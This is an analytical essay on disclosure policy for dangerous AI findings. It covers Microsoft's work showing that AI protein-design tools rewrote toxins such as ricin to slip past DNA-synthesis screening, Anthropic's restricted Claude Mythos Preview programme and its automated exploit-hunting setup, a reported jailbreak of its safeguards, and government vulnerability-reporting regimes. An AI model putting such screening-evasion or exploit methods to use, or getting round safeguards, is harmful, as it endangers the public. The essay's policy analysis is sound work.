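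Keim, who had chaired the biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute, thought the journal was right to publish the warning and redact the sequence. But he thought qualified laboratories should have received the sample sooner, perhaps before publication, and the sequence in confidence. The United States already had rules for sending dangerous microbes to vetted laboratories, which eventually allowed others to test Arnon's claim. Keim thought scientists could share sensitive data with similar care, as hospitals and banks routinely do.

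He suggested giving the data to a neutral third party or setting a date for its release, so that a finder couldn't use security as an excuse to keep rivals out. These correspond to the coordinator and the disclosure deadline in CVD. A coordinator would have helped more in this case, because it could have sent the sample to the CDC in 2011. A deadline would have required publishing the sequence even if every antitoxin had failed.

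## The Paraphrase Project: an AI finding published after its fix

In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could disguise the genes for known toxins. Someone who wants such a gene normally has to order it from a company, and these companies check orders with screening software. Unlike the scientists who altered H5N1, the researchers therefore had vendors to tell, because the software's makers could repair it. They told the makers first, worked with them in confidence for about ten months, and then published in stages. Of all the cases so far, this is the closest to CVD for something an AI system can do, rather than for a flaw it has found in other software.

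### What DNA companies check

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the resulting shape largely determines what the protein does. A biologist who wants to study a protein usually buys the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company such as Twist Bioscience or Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT). A gene-length piece takes about a week to arrive, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), from the US engineering-biology consortium EBRC.

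To avoid selling someone the gene for a toxin, the companies check both the order and the customer. Their software compares the sequence with databases of known toxins and pathogens and flags close matches. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) describes the customer check, which covers who is ordering, where they work and whether their stated purpose is plausible. A flagged order can still go ahead. In June 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, ordered DNA for tests that detect mpox and smallpox. The provider flagged the smallpox sequence and put NIST through further customer checks. NIST then sent the same order to other providers and found that they handled it differently.

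Screening began as a voluntary practice. The companies set up what became the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and it now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. As late as 2024, no country legally required companies to screen orders, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024). *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) reports that the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation.

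The software mostly looks for resemblance to known sequences, which was a reasonable shortcut while nearly every working toxin gene was closely related to a natural one. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium, told Microsoft Research's podcast that AI design tools break the link between resemblance and risk because they can propose proteins that have never existed in nature.

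### A small circle, then the consortium

In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available design tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that screening software missed it but it kept its shape and perhaps its function. They compared this to paraphrasing a sentence. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin, and they wrote an internal report dated 27 October, which Horvitz lists on his project page.

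They took the results to the chief executives and chief scientists of Twist and IDT, whose screening software missed the rewritten versions. They also showed the report to a few trusted contacts, some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called it the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. Horvitz then asked Microsoft's security staff how they handled zero-days, and modelled the response on a computer emergency response team.

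Jacob Beal works at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, he asked the others whom they could safely tell. They decided that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. This was sensible, since there is little benefit in withholding a finding from people who could easily make it themselves. The secret was also fragile, because the design tools were public and the embargo would hold only if nobody else with the right skills thought to try the experiment, or if anyone who did kept quiet.

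Wittmann recalls that the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. But that patch had only been shown to work on ricin, and the team spent most of the following months testing whether the approach worked for other proteins. Around July 2024, the team told the consortium's members what the weakness was, how the patches worked and where to get the updated software. The public first learned of the weakness in December, from the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

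Companies therefore had about five months to install the update before the weakness became public, compared with the 30 days that Project Zero used to allow. Horvitz wrote in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the team delayed disclosure until protective measures were "in place and widely adopted". He did not say how many companies had installed them, so outsiders can't judge how much of the patch gap had closed.

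### What the tests found

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the full results in *Science* on 2 October, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They chose 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins, most of them subject to export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 were viral proteins, which tend to have tightly constrained structures and several functions. They used open-source AI tools to generate roughly 76,000 variants of these proteins, and tested four screening tools on the variants before and after the screening tools were patched.

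The team made none of these proteins. They used software to predict each variant's structure, then scored how confident the prediction was and how closely the structure matched the original. They considered the variants that scored well on both measures most likely to work, and most wanted the patched tools to catch those.

Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported that before the patches, the tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their natural form but missed many of the variants. Results differed widely between tools. One flagged only about 23% of the variants, and some ricin variants escaped detection entirely, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After the patches, the average share of variants flagged rose to 72%.

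Other reports, including the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), put the share still missed at about 3%. That figure covers only the variants most likely to work, while the 72% covers all of them. Missing a variant that would never have folded into a toxin does little harm, and a tool that tried to catch all of those might also stop many harmless orders. The 3% is therefore the better measure of the remaining danger, provided the computer predictions are a good guide to which variants work.

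Not every vendor had updated its software by then, though eWeek reported that most had. Microsoft had tied disclosure to the fix and set no deadline, which was workable because the companies were eager to help. Several, including RTX BBN, Battelle, Aclid, Twist and IDT, also had staff among the paper's authors, so they shared the credit for the repair. The drawback is that people with a stake in the patched tools helped evaluate them. By July 2026, a follow-up by much the same team described all four tools as patched.

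### Two years deciding what to print

Deciding what to publish took longer than fixing the software. Wittmann says the decision took between a year and a half and two years. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author of the paper, is technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. She said experts and government officials gave the team contradictory advice. Some thought researchers should never share such details, because a single misuse of biology could be catastrophic. Others thought nobody could build defences without those details.

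The December preprint left out a lot, including some sensitive details that peer reviewers asked for when the team submitted the paper to Science. Unlike the H5N1 researchers, the team built a system for sharing such details selectively, with help from IBBIS.

They first asked what someone could do with each item, and whether publishing it would add to the risk given that the design tools were already free. Most of the material passed this test, so the Science paper contains much more than the preprint. Three kinds of material did not pass, and IBBIS holds each in a separate tier:

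- the rewritten protein sequences
- those sequences together with a record of which ones the screening tools caught
- the code that produced them

Alexanian thought the sequences alone might make an attacker's work "a bit easier", and that the record of which ones were caught would help quite a bit more. A skilled person could use public tools to gain any ability this material gives an attacker, so withholding it mainly hinders people who lack the skill or patience to do that.

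A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Applicants need a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one, and IBBIS intends most people with a legitimate purpose to get access. If the committee turns someone down, it gives its reasons, and the applicant can dispute them. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material they want and promise in it not to disclose that material.

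Microsoft pays for the system through an endowment it modelled on a Stanford study of AI that is meant to last as long as the university. The arrangement also allows material to be released once the risk has subsided, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Science agreed to publish the paper on these terms. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

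This largely fits Paul Keim's suggestion, after the botulinum dispute, that a neutral third party should hold sensitive data. The custodian is not fully neutral, because the finder funds it and one of its staff helped write the paper. But an endowment gives the finder less leverage than a grant it could decline to renew, and the duty to explain refusals makes it harder to deny access to a rival or a critic on a pretext.

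However, the system has no date for releasing the material, which stays restricted until someone decides that the danger has passed. Horvitz called the system "perpetual gatekeeping". A release date would force a decision, but it would be hard to choose in advance. The withheld sequences came from the design tools of 2023, and there may be less reason to keep the sequences secret as those tools become outdated. Records of what current software misses could stay sensitive for as long as anyone uses that software.

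Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) have already used the system again, depositing the sensitive data from *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* with IBBIS. Alexanian has said that other research groups were discussing similar arrangements. Wittmann hopes that later teams can copy the process instead of spending another year and a half on it, which would be the project's most useful contribution to handling AI findings.

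### Whether the variants would have worked

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, praised the project but pointed out that the team had not made any of the proteins to see whether they acted like the originals. He told NPR that such a test would be an important reality check, in a story Michigan Public carried as *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). The test would also be difficult, because treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

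In a separate study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) got around this by using harmless proteins as stand-ins. They found that AI tools could produce variants with a predicted structure similar to the original's, but the variants did not necessarily keep its activity. The tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped screening. Testing the variants also took a lot of time, skill and money, which an attacker would need too.

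The original weakness was therefore probably less dangerous than the computer results suggested. But the stand-ins may not behave exactly like toxins, and the preprint of the study limits its conclusion to models in common use in early 2024. Horvitz, Wittmann and Diggans took part in the study, so it wasn't an independent check on their earlier work.

The team had reason for secrecy in October 2023, even if it looks unnecessary in hindsight, because nobody knew then how many variants would work. The laboratory results came well after the patches. Waiting for them would have left the screening software unrepaired for longer and probably wouldn't have changed the decision, since the team could repair the software without knowing how severe the weakness was.

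Diggans offered another reason for calm. Twist has had to refer orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and he thinks the number of people really trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero". If he is right, hardly anyone was trying to exploit the weakness during the ten months of secrecy, so the delay did little harm, but publishing early would probably have done little harm too. The case for caution depends on how much damage a single success could do.

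His count also excludes orders that raised no suspicion, because companies refer only those that look suspicious. An order that the software missed would be counted only if it raised suspicion some other way. Counts of secret software attacks have the same gap.

### Repairing the checkpoint when nobody can recall the tool

The design tools that Wittmann used are open source, so nobody can withdraw or update every copy. The same is true of newer ones. Scientific American reported that an open-source model used to design viruses that infect bacteria had already been adapted for other tasks. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes restricting the riskier tools to verified users. This could help with future models but not with those already downloaded.

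Wittmann also doubts that developers could make such a tool safe without making it less useful, because designing a medicine and designing a toxin require the same ability. Nobody can look at a string of amino acids and tell whether the model should have produced it, as a person can with a picture from an image generator. He would therefore put most safeguards elsewhere in the system.

The team's fix applies at the step where a design becomes a physical object. As Alexanian put it, a biological threat can't hurt anyone until someone produces it, and for most people that means placing an order. Software attacks have no equivalent step. Anyone with a working exploit for the PHP flaws could run it without buying anything from a company that might ask questions.

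The repair was manageable because few organisations controlled the checkpoint. The team had four screening tools to test and could use the consortium to reach competing companies that already cooperated on screening. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the US policy institute IFP, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on the problem full-time. A group that small can keep a secret more easily than all the companies that distribute and run PHP.

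Screening has gaps, however. An undated forum post, *More Than Just A, T, C, and G*, estimates that companies screen around 80% of DNA orders, and some laboratories have benchtop machines that make DNA. The patches don't address either gap, but the Microsoft finding doesn't make them worse, since a buyer whose order nobody checks has no reason to disguise it. Extending screening to the rest of the market requires laws or incentives. The US government tried incentives in 2024 with a framework that steered federal research money to companies that screen, though it was rewriting the framework by the time the Science paper appeared.

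The patches have lasted so far. In the 2026 follow-up, the team gave the four tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes. The third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but alternative versions from the same providers did better. The researchers still expect screening based on resemblance to become less effective as design tools improve, and *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) predicts the same.

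The next fix would be software that identifies what a protein does, whatever its sequence. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible because only a small fraction of possible sequences could work as proteins, and suggests starting with toxins as the easiest case. Wittmann called the problem circular, since the software would have to predict the function of a protein that nobody has studied. Early work has begun, but by July 2026 no tool was ready for use on real orders.

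David Relman of Stanford, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's flu paper in 2012, praised the project but said it "leaves us dangling" about how to get ahead of the technology. Diggans's answer is to repeat the study every six months. The design tools it tested were two years old when the paper came out, and he did not know whether the defences still worked against newer ones. A software patch usually removes a particular flaw for good, but this fix will need updating as other people improve the design tools.

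A permanent channel for reports would make the exercise easier to repeat. Alexanian wants IBBIS to help set one up, so that an AI developer who finds another weakness can warn the screening companies before publishing. In 2023, Horvitz reached Diggans by writing to Twist's chief executive.

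## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld while software was repaired

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The repairs would involve much of the world's software, whereas Microsoft's researchers had four screening tools to repair. But Anthropic could decide who used its model, while Microsoft's researchers had no way to withdraw the design tools that had exposed the weakness. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing and kept it from everyone else, so that the defenders could fix the worst flaws before other companies had equally capable models.

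Anthropic was therefore delaying both the publication of the flaws and the release of the model. It reported the flaws privately under its ordinary CVD policy, which had deadlines (since shortened), but it set no release date for the model.

### What Anthropic published on the first day

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) disclosed both the capability and its strength. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. It also took full control of ten fully patched open-source programs in a test where Opus 4.6 took control of none. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues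 (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this skill at building complete attacks was a main reason for restricting the model.

Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its standard report on a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never published one for a model it was not releasing commercially.

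Anthropic withheld nearly all the flaws because more than 99% were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues described a few in detail, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash machines remotely. They conceded that the secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify, and published hash commitments so that readers could check the withheld reports later.

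The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up from earlier models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten runs. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks. Independent testing thus supported the capability within weeks, but the claim of thousands of serious flaws still depended on Anthropic's word.

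### What rivals could learn from the announcement

Rival laboratories learned that such a model was possible and needed no special technique. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack software. The ability had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which other leading developers were also pursuing. A rival could expect to develop the same ability by continuing its existing work.

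The team also explained how it had used the model. It put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. Each copy of the model started from a different file, beginning with those most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy checked whether each report was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Anyone with a good enough model could do the same, so Anthropic had disclosed part of the method as well as the capability's existence and strength.

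The announcement probably did little to speed up Anthropic's nearest competitor. On 30 April, 23 days later, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete the 32-step attack. That was too soon for OpenAI to have built the model in response. According to The Decoder, AISI agreed with Anthropic about where the ability came from. The effect on developers further behind is harder to judge, because they had more time to react.

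Publicity also helped defenders who had no access to the model. Quartz reported that the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called in bank chief executives to discuss the risk. A private launch would have given most organisations less reason to prepare.

### Who received the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for it.

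At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic told reporters that some partners had asked for this because they feared exposing sensitive findings or becoming targets. The rule meant a partner might know about a danger to another company but be unable to warn it. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

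Anthropic changed the terms that month to let partners share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, provided they followed the usual disclosure norms. The change suited banking, where large banks with access to the model were already passing findings to smaller banks that had none. But The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* pointed out that the partners still saw everything first. Outsiders depended on a partner's willingness to share and could not use the model to examine their own code.

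In late April the White House reportedly urged Anthropic not to widen access to the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of discussions with the US government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic had admitted about 200 members, but expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools eventually.

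### Release and recall in June

Anthropic said on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave authorised defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on vulnerability disclosure. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so Anthropic must have had them largely in place when it made the earlier statement. It seems to have accepted a lower standard than that statement implied.

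Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a US export control directive on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

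Anthropic says the letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak had uncovered a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. If the government had no other evidence, the recall took a useful tool from defenders without hindering attackers much. But this account comes from a company that opposed the order and was losing business because of it, and the government may have had evidence it did not share.

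The recall was possible only because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, which is impossible with the published details of a software flaw. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Glasswing members could presumably keep using Mythos Preview.

By October Anthropic was again offering Mythos models, through a verification programme with three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes a first tier for defensive work, which individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can join. The second tier also allows authorised test attacks and admits only organisations. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier, and Anthropic and the US government vet its members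 together.

### Where the repairs got stuck

The public figures cover flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source software. They exclude what Glasswing partners found in their own code.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
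| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| All reports | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Six outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report, and they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. They had confirmed more than 4,000 findings that had not gone to maintainers through this route. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says it has held back many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

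Although review limits how many reports go out, repairs depend on how much time maintainers have. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, which left 4,458 open. If the firms had reviewed every remaining candidate overnight, maintainers would have had far more reports and no more time to deal with them. Some had already asked Anthropic to slow down in the spring, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

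At the average pace since April, about three patches a day, clearing those 4,458 reports would take four years. That estimate is too high, because some of the direct reports will turn out to be false alarms and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. Its May update gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. But that average probably includes only flaws that maintainers have already patched, which would leave out the slowest cases.

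Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, far fewer than Anthropic's 629. Anthropic's figure includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report, which may explain some of the difference. By Garrity's count, maintainers had fixed only 4% of the reported flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained just 15 fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new findings.

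Anthropic has moved some of the checking to maintainers so that it can report more flaws. In April it said contractors were validating every report before sending it. By November, 63% of its reports had gone to maintainers without that independent review, in some cases at the maintainers' own request. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanner. Investigating false reports leaves volunteers less time to fix real flaws.

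The slow repairs have not yet led to many known attacks. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 publicly numbered flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on two. But nearly all the unpatched flaws are still secret, so the low number of attacks is weak evidence of what would happen if attackers found them.

Anthropic has since argued that hunting for flaws one at a time scales poorly. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes its alternative of reducing the amount of code that a stranger can reach. After one such report, the developers of the remote-access program OpenSSH put about 20% of its code out of reach of users who had not logged in. A change like this protects against undiscovered flaws in that code, and it spares maintainers from having to address each flaw separately.

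### How long the head start lasted

In April, Anthropic estimated that another company would release a model with similar cyber skills in six to 18 months. AISI published its first results for GPT-5.5 just over three weeks later. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three, a difference too small to show which model is better at it. GPT-5.5 did better on a range of smaller tasks.

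Mythos Preview then pulled ahead again. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed the attack in six of ten runs, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It was also the only model to complete a second, harder simulation. Anthropic may therefore have kept some lead, but it was much smaller than the company had predicted.

Defenders kept their head start after a rival arrived, because OpenAI put strict guardrails on its public models and offered less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. Open-weight models pose a greater danger, because anyone can download their trained parameters and users can remove the safeguards. As with the protein-design tools, nobody can withdraw the copies.

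AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Counting from 7 April, a lag of four to seven months would mean that open models match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of forecast because the open models had caught up only with systems released before Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance.

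A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, arrived that same month. It completed the 32-step attack in one of ten runs, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its US government counterpart, CAISI. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the parameters. But on average it reached only step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never built an exploit that ran an attacker's code, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

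| What ended | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's clear lead over its nearest rival | 30 April | 23 days |
| The restriction to selected defenders | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| The closed models' monopoly on completing AISI's attack | July | 14 to 16 weeks |
| The whole lead over open-weight models, if AISI's gap held | August to November | 4 to 7 months |

A newer estimate is at the longer end of AISI's range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. That would move the last date in the table to October or November. Defenders probably had about six months before attackers could run a comparable model privately, and about three months before attackers could run a weaker one that sometimes succeeded.

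By then the best closed models had moved well ahead. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. AISI had not planted any route for them to find. A typical run by the newer model took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

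The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, no security staff were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, the result suggests progress since April, when Mythos Preview was not reliable against hardened networks. Maintainers now have to prepare for open-weight models with these newer abilities while most of the flaws reported to them since the spring remain unfixed.

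### Who benefited from the restriction

The case for restricting the model is strongest for companies that could fix their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits from those fixes. CNA reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day.

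It is less clear how much of this work needed the restricted model. In the three weeks before Anthropic's May update, its business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. By then, volunteer maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributed the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A capable model helps most when the people running it can also ship the fix, and large firms are more likely to be able to do both.

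The Comcast paper for Aspen Digital predicted that private selection would leave gaps, because no single company knows all the technology that critical infrastructure depends on. Anthropic's own account supports this prediction: the company said in June that its first group had included too few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The Comcast paper also warned that early access could distort competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, sell security products, and for two months they had a tool that most of their competitors could not buy.

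Outsiders also had trouble checking the benefits that Anthropic claimed. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some of its partners. The dashboard's 94.2% rate of valid findings comes from firms that Anthropic hired, and it counts as valid flaws already reported by others or unlikely to be fixed by the maintainer. Of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated serious and reviewers had checked by May, 91% were real but only 62% were serious.

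Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found two duplicates in the ledger in September. By November there were about 1,654, more than a fifth of all entries. If most of them match other people's reports, rediscovery is now much more common than the 2017 studies found, and secrecy protected those flaws less than Anthropic hoped. But they may just be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

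On balance, the restriction was reasonable in April. AISI had confirmed that the model was a real advance, and a few months' notice was worth having even if Anthropic overstated the number of serious flaws. The programme's main weakness was how it divided its funding. Anthropic provided $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million to open-source security organisations, but the programme turned out to be short of people to check reports and write patches. The Comcast paper argues that governments may need to share the cost of such work, as they sometimes have for large repairs.

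## Who receives the report: government channels and the proposed clearinghouse for AI capabilities

Anthropic decided for itself who would learn what Mythos Preview could do and who could use it. A law could instead require developers to report a dangerous capability to a government office, which would then warn those who can protect against it. Some governments already collect reports of software flaws in this way. But governments also run intelligence services, which can use an unpatched flaw to break into other countries' networks.

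### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report any flaw in their products, or in products they use, to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering it. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists this rule. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the vendor and the ministry, and they may not release code that shows how to exploit it. A researcher who privately reports a flaw to a vendor operating in China may therefore also be informing the Chinese government.

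*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry then shares the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency team, which runs a database open to selected partners. The partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service; a military contractor with links to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem; and a university centre responsible for research on "attack and defense".

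The reports can therefore reach people whose job is to attack, but the evidence that those people use them is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days, and called this a likely result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso conceded that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security was delaying publication of critical flaws so that hackers could use them, but those flaws came from an older, voluntary database. Neither company traced a particular report from the industry ministry to an attack.

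The intelligence service also receives reports of flaws from security companies. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 such companies, which together provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. The 2021 rule added the flaws that vendors find in their own products or hear about from outside researchers, which the government had previously missed.

China's industry ministry has punished a company that followed ordinary CVD. In November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, and privately told the team that maintains it. According to the Atlantic Council, the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud subsidiary from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Companies that do business in both China and the United States may not be able to satisfy both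 governments. According to Linklaters' *US China Tech Between an IT Rock and a Hard Place*, their Chinese subsidiaries can be fined for failing to report a flaw, while breaking US export rules on cybersecurity information can lead to prosecution.

An early report helps an attacker more when the embargo is longer. Vendors worked on the Howyar flaw for 189 days before publication, so if one of them had been subject to the Chinese rule, the ministry would have known about the flaw about six months before the public. Under Anthropic's coming 30-day deadline, the ministry's lead would be at most about four weeks. A finder who distrusts a government recipient therefore has a reason to prefer a short deadline, even if the vendor needs more time.

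### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

US companies generally have no duty to report newly found security flaws to the government, but government agencies find or buy flaws themselves. They decide what to do with them through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, agencies submit newly discovered, non-public flaws to a board with members from the intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board weighs the danger to users against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, then decides whether to tell the vendor. Each year, it reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

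The charter favours disclosure, and the civilian departments on the board give users some representation. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which uses software flaws for spying, runs the board's secretariat, and outsiders see few of the decisions. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can also keep a flaw out of the normal review. The case for keeping any flaw secret weakens as language models make it more likely that someone else will find it.

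The European Union has a narrower reporting rule. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The warning goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents that affect their products.

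The rule covers only flaws already under attack, so attackers know about a flaw before any government is warned. A finder's ordinary private report stays with the vendor. The danger is that many national teams may learn of an attack before a patch exists, because the first team normally passes the warning to teams in other countries where the product is available. It can delay this on security grounds in exceptional cases. The rule is a better compromise than China's, because governments hear about the flaws that most urgently need a response without collecting all the others.

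### Early proposals for AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) discussed whether AI researchers should adopt a practice similar to coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It treated flaws in AI systems separately from research results that someone could misuse. Researchers might report flaws privately to the system's developers or commercial users, as they do with other software. For hazardous results, the report described possible institutions that would delay publication until safeguards or a secure way to use the technology existed. The researchers would still get credit for making the discovery first.

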